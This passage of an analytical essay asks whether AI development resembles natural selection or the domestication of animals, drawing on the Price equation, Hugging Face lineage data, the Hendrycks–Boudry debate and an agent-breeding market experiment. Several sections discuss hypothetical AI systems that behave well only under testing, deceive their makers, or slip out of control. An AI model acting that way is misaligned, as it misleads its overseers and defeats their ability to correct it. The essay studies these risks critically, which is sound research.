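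The arithmetic also shows that a population can meet all three conditions without changing. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth is heritable and wealthier individuals have more offspring, but offspring also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. With Brandon's numbers, these effects cancel out. Hendrycks seems to allow for such cases in an appendix, where he more carefully requires that variation be retained "without developmental bias". But a company that corrects the same fault in every new version introduces this kind of bias. Selection may still favour the fault, as it favoured flattery in the example, but we can't deduce from the three conditions that the fault will spread.

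### What is it that evolves?

To put real numbers into the equation, a researcher has to decide what to count. AI development offers at least five candidates.

| Possible unit | What could count as a descendant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A set of parameters | A copy that someone has altered | Most copies are identical, so they add no variation |
| A released model | A derivative or a successor | The successor may start again from random parameters |
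| A technique | The same technique in another model | Engineers often change it as they adopt it |
| A product | The next version, or a rival's imitation | It may borrow from many earlier products |
| A firm | A spin-off, or a firm that imitates it | Firms mostly grow instead of reproducing |

Whether a model counts as "fit" depends on whether we are counting models or firms, and the choice can reverse the result. A firm can prosper while it retires every model it has made. Another could publish a model's parameters and go bankrupt, even as outsiders make thousands of derivatives of that model.

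In discussing selection in biology, the philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which do well or badly in their environment. Genes are replicators, and animals are interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* treats questions about the two as separate debates. In AI, a technique or a set of parameters could be the replicator, and a product the interactor. For example, customers judge a chatbot, while rival engineers copy the way its makers trained it.

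Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, names information as the level of selection that matters for AI. This usefully counts techniques that spread between companies, but it weakens the link between what spreads and how any particular machine behaves. A training method may reach every company after the model that introduced it is no longer in use. It could have spread because it was cheap, without having made that first model any better at surviving.

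Borrowing from several sources makes the counting harder still. For sexual reproduction, Price credited each parent with half of every offspring conceived, which makes sense because each parent supplies about half of the genes. A model has no such natural shares if its makers took its design from one company, its data from another and its training method from a third. Boudry and Friederich expect AI lineages to become increasingly tangled in this way, and say that natural selection "loses traction" as this happens. But bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and natural selection certainly works on them. Tangling does let a trait spread without its original carriers leaving any more descendants. In the Price equation, a trait that a new model gets from outside its lineage belongs to the transmission term.

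### Training a model is not selection among models

A model's parameters change more during training than at any other time, so it would matter a good deal if training were itself a form of natural selection. There is a serious mathematical case for the comparison. Frank uses the Price equation to show that natural selection and most learning algorithms share one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ stands for the traits or parameters, and f is the slope, or how much performance changes as each of them changes. M rescales the step in each direction, b covers extra influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In ordinary gradient descent, M is the step size. In natural selection, M describes how much the population varies and which traits vary together. *Direct From Darwin* derives advanced training methods from evolutionary equations.

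But different processes can obey the same equation, as a weight on a spring and a current in some electrical circuits do. Training and natural selection differ in what M means. In natural selection, M is zero if all the members of a population are identical, and selection then has no effect. Gradient descent can improve a single set of parameters because it calculates the slope directly instead of comparing variants. In terms of the Price equation, there is one model before the step and one after it, so its fitness is 1, the covariance is zero, and the entire improvement falls in the transmission term.

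Frank observes that Adam, a widely used training method, draws on the sequence of parameters it has already passed through, and he treats this sequence as a population spread over time. A defender of the analogy could therefore argue that a training run contains a population. This fairly describes where Adam gets its information, but each state in the sequence has exactly one successor, so none out-reproduces another.

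Selection does take place around training. Developers often train several small versions with different settings, test them and discard most. Godfrey-Smith considers a similar case, in which disease kills one type of animal faster than another and no animal reproduces. He regards such culling as part of natural selection but not enough by itself. The survivors must also become the starting point for new variants. Some software meets this requirement. In population-based training, many models learn side by side, and the program periodically replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. This satisfies all three of Lewontin's conditions, though engineers decide what counts as best.

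Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring attempts more likely, is a less obvious case. Price called trial-and-error learning "simply learning by selection", and by his definition the attempts are under selection. But the population being selected consists of pieces of behaviour within one model. We may learn a lot about which habits the model will acquire by studying this selection, but the model itself is still not an organism with rivals and offspring.

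### The family trees on Hugging Face

The best records of descent among AI models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to use and alter. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models on the site. Developers there can record which earlier model theirs came from, and how they made it:

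- Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually for a narrower purpose.
- Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely.
- An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how the model behaves.
- Merging combines the parameters of two or more models.

These records form family trees. One begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. The original has eighteen children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two have children of their own, and one of those has many more descendants than the other. Some other lines on the site reach nearly 40 generations.

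To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared models' labels, such as task, language and licence. They scored each pair of models by how many terms their labels shared, giving more weight to unusual terms, and repeated the analysis with five other measures. They used only fine-tuned models, so that each had a single parent. Members of the same family were considerably more alike than models picked at random, which is good evidence of retention, at least in the labels.

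They also found that siblings were usually more alike than parent and child, the reverse of what random mutation would produce. If a parent has 100 labels and each child changes ten of them at random, a child will differ from its parent in ten places but from its sibling in nearly twenty, because both have changed. If the children all change the same ten labels in the same way, the siblings will be identical to each other but still differ from their parent in ten places. The real models were closer to this second pattern. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation on Hugging Face is fast and directed.

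Individual traits tend to change in consistent directions. Descendants of multilingual models tend to list only English. Licences differ between parent and child models in about 15% of 320,065 recorded cases, and the changes are mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, even where this may break the terms of the original. Laufer and colleagues ordered the twenty most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran in the same direction, and 84% did. If the changes were random, no ordering could have captured much more than half.

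This evidence supports the process claim only to a limited extent. Labels are a poor substitute for DNA, because a gene helps to build the animal, while changing a model's licence would not change how the model behaves. About 30% of derivative models have documentation that contains a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some siblings may look alike because their makers used the same tool. The study also leaves out relationships that developers did not record, and it doesn't cover closed models, which the leading companies run on their own computers.

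The drift towards English and towards permissive licences is a change between parents and their children, so it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressures from the market and from developers' habits lie behind the drift. This is quite plausible, but such pressures would act on what people do to a model after they have chosen it. To find selection, a researcher would have to test whether English-only models, for example, leave more descendants than multilingual ones because they are English-only. The family trees are strong evidence that AI models have lineages and inherit traits, and that some models leave far more descendants than others, but they are much weaker evidence that selection is causing the traits to change.

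### How new abilities enter a lineage

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same records to study a trait that matters more than a licence, the ability to handle images as well as text. Of 22,928 recorded cases in which someone fine-tuned a text-generating model, only 50, or about 0.2%, produced a model listed as handling both. If the ability had evolved by small steps, we would expect text-only models to produce such descendants more regularly. When the parent already had the ability, about 66% of its fine-tuned children were listed as having it too.

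Vision is inherited fairly well among AI models but rarely appears through ordinary modification. About 60% of the models with vision have no recorded parent, though many of these still contain an older language model, so the records understate how much they inherited. Adding vision to a language model takes new data and new components to connect the two, and engineers have to plan for that. Boudry and Friederich predicted that AI would change through large designed steps, and the vision models support that prediction.

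Cebrian also found that a handful of models had most of the offspring. Among image-and-text models, one document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver was the parent in 28% of recorded parent-child pairs, and the top three parents accounted for 49%. He compares this to the founder effect in biology, in which a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common there.

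The comparison partly supports Hendrycks, since the models certainly differ greatly in reproductive success. But his own careful wording of the conditions requires that a trait help cause the difference in success, and a founder's traits can become common just because it arrived first. Developers may have chosen the Naver model because it was the best available, or because it was early, free and familiar. The counts are consistent with either explanation. Comparing models that came out at the same time with similar publicity would be more informative.

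Other researchers in 2026 looked for signs of descent in models' parameters. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of language models and could tell from the parameters alone whether two models had independent origins, belonged to the same series or shared a base model. This partly answers the worry about labels, because it shows that descent leaves traces in the part of a model that determines what it does. Working out which of two related models is the ancestor is harder. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes a method for this and tests it against family records from Hugging Face, which again depend on what developers chose to declare. An older rule, which picks the model with the smaller parameters as the parent, scored anywhere from 0% to 79% in those tests.

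If methods like these become reliable, researchers could reconstruct models' family trees without relying on anyone's honesty or memory. They would still need access to the models' parameters, which the leading companies rarely give. For now, the evidence of descent is strongest for freely available models and their derivatives, and weakest for the powerful commercial systems that most of the argument is about.

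### How much the conditions establish

The minimal definition of natural selection fits at least some AI models. The derivative models on Hugging Face vary, resemble their parents and leave very different numbers of descendants. Boudry and Friederich, who reject Hendrycks's conclusion, grant that AI development meets this definition. It does not fit an ordinary training run, and whether it fits successive commercial models depends on what we count as a descendant.

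Many things besides AI meet the three minimal conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks lists ten, including languages, legal systems, musical genres and car designs. Languages differ, children learn them from their parents, and some forms of speech catch on while others die out. Car designs also differ, manufacturers base new models on old ones, and the reliable and economical designs sell better. This does not imply that cars will act against people. Hendrycks agrees, and notes that cars are not agents and that political parties, another item on his list, cannot exist without people. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the danger he sees in AI must come from what AI systems can do and how far they depend on us, rather than from the three conditions, which cars also meet.

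He also argues that natural selection is assured once the conditions hold, and that only its intensity is uncertain, depending on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how fiercely their makers compete. These factors don't determine which traits will spread. In the example of the three chatbots, selection favoured flattery equally strongly in both versions of the story, but flattery rose in one and fell in the other. Selection could equally have favoured candour if users had preferred it. To predict what AI systems will be like, we need to know which traits get them copied and what developers change between versions, neither of which Lewontin's conditions specify.

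The conditions for natural selection are still useful for identifying where problems might return. If people keep choosing to copy the most flattering versions of a model, flattery will start to rise again as soon as the developer stops correcting it. A developer who reduces flattery in each new version might miss this risk, because the average falls and the problem looks solved.

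## Is AI development closer to breeding than to natural selection?

A developer who removes flattery from each new model works much like a breeder. Darwin, who learned a great deal from breeders, called selection methodical when people choose which animals to mate to reach a standard they have set for the breed. His example of unconscious selection is a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, with no thought of changing the breed.

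AI development involves both methodical and unconscious selection. A company selects methodically when it scores several candidate models for honesty and releases the winner. Users select unconsciously when they favour the chatbot they find most agreeable, since few of them are trying to influence future chatbots. Natural selection would require AI systems to spread without anyone choosing to copy them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry names computer viruses as the closest existing example.

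Darwin drew two contrasts between breeders and nature. He wrote that breeders select for their own good, while natural selection works only for the good of the organism. He also wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", while natural selection can act on every internal organ. People who expect AI to stay obedient tend to rely on the first contrast, and their critics on the second.

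### Where AI sits in Darwinian space

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed that populations can be more or less Darwinian. He imagined a space with an axis for each feature that matters, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits, or how much an individual's success depends on its own qualities rather than luck. Populations that evolve in the textbook way lie in one region, which he called paradigmatic, and marginal cases lie further out. Boudry and Friederich's examples of marginal cases include empires, which grow and shrink but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating.

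Natural selection needs copying that is very accurate but not perfect, because errors supply new variants. The machinery that copies DNA miscopies about one letter in 100,000, and proofreading and repair reduce this to at most about one in ten billion. A human cell has about six billion letters to copy, so on average it makes less than one lasting mistake. Computers, by contrast, normally copy a model's parameters exactly, so new variants have to come from deliberate changes.

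The size of the steps matters because of what biologists call the fitness landscape, in which each point is a possible design and its height is that design's fitness. Where the landscape is smooth, small changes in design make small differences to fitness, so a population can climb gradually. Where it is rugged, even a small change may sharply reduce fitness. Engineers can sometimes skip the poor designs in between by making one large change, as they did when they gave language models the ability to handle images. A fine-tuned model usually differs much less from its parent than a new flagship model does, and in this respect it is more like an ordinary organism.

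Horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between lineages, is far more common in AI than among animals. Bats will never acquire the wing that birds evolved, as the engineer Eric Drexler notes in *The Resource Frame* (2026), whereas a research team can use another team's invention as soon as it reads about it.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important factor. Engineers can use it both when they create variants and when they choose among them, but choosing has the larger effect. If a breeder keeps only the gentlest puppies, the breed will become gentler even though every mutation was random.

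The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one as a parent, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result on coding problems. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels see work of this kind as a step towards "evolvable AI", AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the warning they published in April 2026. Boudry replies that people chose the two sets of coding problems that largely determine which programs reproduce, so the selection is still human even though a machine supplies the variation.

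New commercial models are therefore far from the paradigmatic region, and derivatives on Hugging Face are somewhat nearer. These positions are of limited use for prediction, because the space has no rule for combining its axes and some axes have little to do with character. Bacteria swap genes between lineages, which makes them less than paradigmatic but also helps them spread resistance to antibiotics. Knowing who selects AI systems, and what they select for, is more useful.

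### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI systems qualify as domesticated. House cats only half qualify, because most of them roam freely and choose their own mates. People at OpenAI decided to build a successor to GPT-4 and when to release it. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Even when a program breeds and culls candidates automatically, people start the process and decide what to do with the candidates that survive.

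Domesticated systems can be dangerous. An army that repeatedly bases its next design on the deadliest of its autonomous weapons is domesticating them in this sense.

Control is also less centralised than the word "domestication" suggests. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, hobbyists, platforms and competitors can make versions to suit themselves. Boudry quotes Müller and his co-authors as saying that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He replies that it closely resembles the history of husbandry, since nobody ran a central programme for medieval crops or dogs, and thousands of farmers and owners made their own choices, often unconsciously. He adds that breeders with different tastes will pull AI in different directions, making it less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

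His history is right, but his argument about tastes works only for traits on which breeders disagree. Dog owners wanted very different sizes and coats, but nearly all wanted a dog that would not bite the family. If most people who choose AI systems prefer cheap and agreeable ones, thousands of independent choices will favor those same traits. That should discourage aggression, but it could also encourage flattery, which is rather worrying.

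### From selection to selfishness

People who predict how machines will behave from their origins have reached opposite conclusions. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that there is no reason to expect machines to have a drive for dominance. As Boudry and Friederich present the argument, natural selection gave people such drives, and machines will not be products of natural selection. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that unless people programmed advanced AI correctly, natural selection would favour the systems that put their own survival first.

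Zador and LeCun's argument rules out one source of such drives, but there could be others. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once it's switched off. This idea, called instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on evolution. So even if machines did not evolve, they might still try to survive.

Hendrycks argues for the view that Sutskever only stated. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

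By "selfish" he means behaviour, intended or not, that helps an organism or system to propagate, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. Killing the cubs makes the mother ready to mate sooner, so a gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon become less common.

His commercial version concerns the rules that companies give their AI agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents will usually do the same thing, but occasionally a crime will be profitable and the rival will pull ahead. Other companies then copy the more successful agent, and fewer agents are told never to break the law.

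The definition of selfishness here is too broad to support the alarming conclusion that AI systems will deceive people and resist being switched off. Hendrycks writes that when an AI automates a task and leaves someone jobless, this is often selfish behaviour. By that standard, the power loom and the tractor were selfish too. If the word covers nearly anything that harms somebody as it spreads, it is neither surprising nor very alarming that successful AI systems will be selfish. The conclusion needs an argument about deception and resistance to shutdown in particular.

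Boudry and Friederich object instead that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". When he shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, he uses the term in the minimal sense, which includes breeding. When he says that natural selection produces selfishness, his evidence comes from lions and parasites, which evolved by blind selection. The argument works only if the term keeps one meaning. Dogs are a counterexample to the claim that selection in the minimal sense produces selfishness, because owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least prevent it from breeding, so this kind of selfishness lowers the dog's fitness.

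The objection succeeds against the argument as stated, but the argument can be read more charitably. Hendrycks also predicts that competition will weaken safety measures and that companies will hand over more decisions to AI, until people no longer really choose which systems survive. His claim is then that breeding will turn into blind selection. This reading avoids the shift of meaning, but it makes the argument depend on the prediction, which Lewontin's conditions don't support. Boudry and Friederich doubt that competition must have this effect, since aviation and nuclear power became safer despite being competitive industries.

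They also warn against describing bred traits as selfish. Saying that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears is not exactly false, but it explains nothing, because we already know that people like floppy ears. In another passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more of its active ingredient. Boudry replies that the breeding served human purposes, as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive.

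He is right about the purposes, but his own example shows that domestication can do a lot of harm. The cigarette is a thoroughly domesticated product. It became more addictive because its makers wanted sales, and it killed customers whose choices had made it a success. An AI system could become harmful in the same way without having any drive to survive.

### What training selects for

Drexler thinks talk of selfish machines comes from a "creature frame", the habit of expecting any intelligent system to behave like an animal. In AI development, he says, training selects parameters that reduce errors, and researchers select designs that learn efficiently, training methods that reliably produce useful systems, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. A system's own survival is not the target at any of these stages.

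Every ancestor of every living animal, going back billions of years, survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else an animal does. For an AI system, self-preservation is optional. A chatbot can stay on a disk for a year and then work as well as before, while an animal that did nothing for a year would die. Many copies of a system can also pool what they learn from their separate work, so the knowledge persists even if no individual copy does.

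He compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often in ways that made them less fit for life in the wild. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did and depend on people to manage them.

But models also learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to stay alive, gain power and carry out long-term plans. A model can pick up these patterns and reproduce them in contexts that prompt them. Natural selection can therefore influence machines that never had to compete for survival, because it shaped the people whose fears and ambitions appear in that writing. Zador and LeCun's argument leaves out this route.

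Drexler says that developers can change such learned patterns more easily than they could change a basic drive, because the patterns depend on context. Boudry cites an example from the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, in which a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. The distinction between a learned pattern and a drive is useful to people trying to fix the problem, but it matters less to those harmed by it. If an agent with access to a company's bank account imitates a person who refuses to be dismissed, the company could lose its money whether or not the agent has a drive to survive.

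His main worry is that selection will produce systems that please people in ways that harm them. He points to social media, where companies chose software that held users' attention, and it also caused addiction and political polarisation. Much of this is what Darwin called unconscious selection. Dog owners who liked flat faces, for example, unintentionally produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

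Drexler is less convincing when he claims that the burden of proof favours him. He says pessimists must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only to show that some designs stay under control. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but not to Hendrycks, who grants that some developers may build well-behaved systems and argues that other systems will displace them. To answer Hendrycks, Drexler would also have to show that people will keep choosing the safe designs.

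Selection also doesn't need a target. Suppose customers become attached to a model and protest when its maker plans to retire it, so the company keeps it running and builds the next model to be just as endearing. Nobody trained either model to survive, but the trait that prolonged the first one's use has spread to the second. This is fairly harmless when the trait is an endearing manner, but not when it is a tendency to make people dependent on the system.

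Drexler replies that the instrumental convergence argument applies only to systems that act on their own long-term goals, and that a system can reason about such goals without having any. He accepts that certain kinds of training, or a company's pursuit of profit, could produce systems that do act on such goals. So he is describing what happens by default, and developers who want tireless autonomous agents may build something else.

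### Breeders see only the outside

The arguments so far for domestication assume that breeders can tell which animals are good. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that this will hold for AI. They say that as systems become more complex, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers will see what a system does without understanding why, and so will miss rare but catastrophic failures.

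A developer's tests can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000, and its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations. There is about a 90% chance that every test goes well. If the public then holds a million conversations with the model every day, it will fail about ten times a day. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote with approval, argued that systems which fail to serve us would have very low fitness and quickly disappear. However, people will drop such systems only if they notice the failure.

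Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that testers may see only the surface but says that breeders were always in this position. They bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. In their joint paper, he and Friederich admit that this sometimes went wrong, as when potato breeders accidentally produced poisonous varieties. They think engineers who work with opaque AI are returning to an older craft, based more on trial and error than on theory.

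Breeding shows that selection on outward traits can work very well, and that people can domesticate what they do not understand. But breeders could learn from their accidents because most were small. A bad potato variety poisoned only the people who ate it, and other farmers were growing different varieties. A popular AI model runs with the same parameters on a great many computers, so a hidden fault appears everywhere at once.

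### Behaving well for the test

A sufficiently capable AI system might know that its makers are selecting it for certain traits, whereas a dog does not know that its owner is deciding whether to breed from it. The system could work out what its makers are looking for and display those traits until they release it. Boudry and Friederich raise this objection to their own argument, and Hendrycks raised it before them.

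They give two replies. The first is that the objection is circular. It is supposed to explain how AI could become selfish despite domestication, but a system would hide its motives only if it were already selfish. The second is that the scenario isn't Darwinian unless deception builds up over many generations, with each model a little more selfish than the last and the designers failing to respond effectively. They know of no good reason to expect that.

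The charge of circularity is fair if the first selfish motive has to come from selection among models. But it could come from human text, as Drexler describes, or from training that rewards a system for pursuing a goal over a long period. Selection would then only have to fail to remove it. A model also doesn't need a motive to defeat a test. If one version of a model behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only in situations that resemble the tests, the testers will give them equal scores, so selection won't favour the first. If the second is also slightly cheaper to run, the company will choose it.

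The second reply is correct, since a model that learned to deceive in a single training run would not be an example of natural selection. But it leaves open how AI systems will behave, which is what people want to know. Boudry and Friederich concede that, in a catastrophe, it would be small consolation to learn that natural selection was not the cause.

Boudry later went further and denied that language models deceive at all. In biology, he says, deception benefits the deceiver. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't understand the deception, but its genes spread when the pattern works. A language model gets no such benefit, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone after deployment.

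Before deployment, though, the company chooses the version that satisfies its testers and copies it onto thousands of machines. If that version satisfied them by misleading them, then misleading behaviour has helped it to spread. This is much the same feedback that he describes in moths. Even after deployment, users' preferences affect which model a developer builds on next.

Boudry also argues that selection pressure works against deception, because AI companies retrain models that show it, and that newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a system acts as its makers intend. "This is domestication working as advertised," he writes. But companies can only retrain a model for the deception they catch. A developer that corrects every lie it detects and releases whatever passes is selecting partly for honesty and partly for lies that are hard to detect. Scores would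 rise in either case, so they don't show how much of each we are getting. Evidence from outside the tests, such as unannounced checks on systems in ordinary use, would be more informative.

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's most distinctive objection in the April paper is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, whereas breeders selected animals for traits like coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. People can control animals because people have greater cognitive ability. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape control.

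Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which programmers have selected for greater ability for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than they used to be. In his view, greater ability does not by itself produce a desire for dominance, which has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

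Escaping control takes both the ability and some tendency to use it, and each side is right about a different one. Chess is a poor guide to ability, because a program that calculates more moves ahead learns nothing about its operators, while an agent that gets better at writing code, planning and persuading gains the skills an escape would require. Those skills don't make it more inclined to escape, however, and the chess example partly supports that point. The claim about breeders is also too simple. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to be clever and to take direction, and got both, although no sheepdog has come close to outwitting its owner in general.

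The equation that Frank uses for selection can make the disagreement exact. If we leave out noise and other influences, the version for two traits is

change in ability = A*s* + C*t*

change in controllability = C*s* + B*t*

- *s* and *t* are the strength of selection for ability and for controllability.
- A and B are how much each trait varies in the population.
- C is how far the two vary together. It is negative if the abler systems tend to be the less controllable ones.

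If developers select only for ability, *t* is zero and controllability changes by C*s*. For coat colour and obedience, C is presumably close to zero, so breeders selecting for colour could ignore the effect on obedience. Müller and his co-authors in effect claim that C is negative for AI, while for Boudry's chess programs it is zero.

Suppose that A and B are 1, C is −0.5 and *s* is 2. Ability then rises by 2 in each generation and controllability falls by 1. Developers can stop the fall by also selecting for controllability, with *t* equal to 1, but ability will then rise by only 1.5. So when C is negative, developers can still maintain control, but ability improves more slowly. Müller and colleagues mention this trade-off between usefulness and controllability. They evidently think control is worth some loss of usefulness, because the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* proposes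 reshaping selection to work against deception and loss of control, which means raising *t* in the equation. This will help only if developers select for real controllability, not just the appearance of it in tests.

### An experiment in breeding agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) clearly demonstrates in AI that selection for one trait can ruin another. The researchers bred populations of twenty AI agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents had to solve a problem that involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

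Every agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. A language model wrote the new agent's instructions by rewording those of one of the five most profitable survivors, without being told what the market rewarded. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten populations in which they removed agents at random, to see what effect the rewording had by itself.

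| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. This happened because the model does sums better when it writes out its working, and the surviving agents were instructed not to. One agent's instructions described it as "a silent calculator". Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82. In the equation above, C was large, and the market set *t* to zero.

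Accuracy rose in the populations where agents were removed at random, although with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. If the rise was real, rewording tended to make agents more accurate, but selection for lower text charges was strong enough to overcome that effect. In the Price equation, this would be a negative selection term outweighing a positive transmission term. Selection also narrowed the population quickly. In eight of the ten runs that charged for text, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

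These results give some support to each side. The market with fines is an example of successful domestication, since it rewarded accuracy and the agents became accurate. The market that charged for text shows that people can write the rules and improve the trait they pay for, yet end up with nearly useless agents. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming. Selection produced a harmful trait without any selfish motive to start from, which counts against the view that only blind selection or bad intentions are cause for worry.

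They compare the cheap, inaccurate agents to the selfish AI that Hendrycks predicted. The comparison fits his broad definition, because these agents did well at their customers' expense, but it doesn't fit the frightening version, because a customer who checked the answers would have driven the agents out of business, and they could not have resisted.

The experiment also doesn't show whether C is negative for intelligence and control. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits they already knew to be linked, and they used one model and one kind of task. But researchers could use the same method to test the disputed case. They could select agents for success at long, difficult tasks and measure, without selecting for it, how often the agents stop when someone tells them to. If obedience held steady over many generations, Boudry's chess programs would look like a better guide to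 AI in general. If it fell, developers would know roughly how much selection for control they needed to add, and how much ability they would lose by doing so.

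## Do markets select technologies as nature selects organisms?

Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the payment rules for their simulated markets, but nobody writes all the rules of a real market. Customers, rivals, investors and courts together determine which products last, and the outcome may be one that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich accept that many markets meet Lewontin's minimal conditions. Economists have argued for decades about how far the resemblance to natural selection goes beyond that.

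### Survival without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) suggested that economists look at firms' results instead of assuming, as textbooks usually do, that firms choose whatever brings the most profit. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. He objected that maximising profit makes no sense as a guide to action when the future is uncertain, because one plan might offer a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of ruin, and neither is "the" profit-maximising choice.

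In his extreme case, travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be moving, even though no driver planned anything.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine then have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often. The average surviving firm therefore uses fewer workers per machine than the average firm did before, even if every employer told the truth.

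Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

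He thought that real businesses copy whatever seems to have worked for others, rather than acting at random, and that they sometimes innovate by copying badly. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

In 1953 Milton Friedman used survival to defend the assumption that Alchian had wanted to drop, that firms maximise their returns. Friedman pointed out that the leaves of a tree grow as if each were seeking the most sunlight, though leaves seek nothing. In the same way, firms that happen to act as if they were maximising their returns will prosper and expand, while the others lose the resources they need to continue. He concluded that economists may make the assumption even if no manager has ever done the calculation.

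This conclusion is stronger than Alchian's reasoning supports. A firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, and he remarked that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits". If all airlines waste fuel, the least wasteful one wins. Competition can select only from what somebody has tried, so if no company offers a thoroughly tested AI model, buyers can't make thorough testing the norm.

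### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, an economist later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the analogy in 1952. *Economics and Biology* (2020) quotes her main argument. Organisms tend to multiply geometrically, yet the numbers of a species stay roughly constant, so Darwin inferred that more are born than can live and that they must struggle for existence. Firms don't breed, so an economist needs another reason to expect too many of them. The usual reason is that people want to make money and keep starting businesses wherever they see a chance to. If people acted at random instead, nothing would ensure that they founded more firms than the market could support.

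Penrose was right that the analogy can't replace an account of what people want. AI companies compete as hard as they do because their founders and investors expect enormous rewards, and would compete less if those expectations fell. Her argument shows that competitive pressure comes from people's motives and can change with them, but it doesn't show that selection is absent once people have those motives.

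Penrose also had a political worry, which Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* She thought that talk of natural laws made the growth of firms seem inevitable and drew attention away from human decisions and public policy. She cited a remark, credited to John D. Rockefeller, that compared the growth of a large business to the American Beauty rose, whose splendour requires the sacrifice of the early buds around it. The remark describes this as a law of nature, even though a gardener cuts off the buds. Penrose later became much friendlier to evolutionary economics, but her worry still seems fair to raise about anyone who describes the decisions of a few AI companies as the next stage of evolution.

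### What firms inherit

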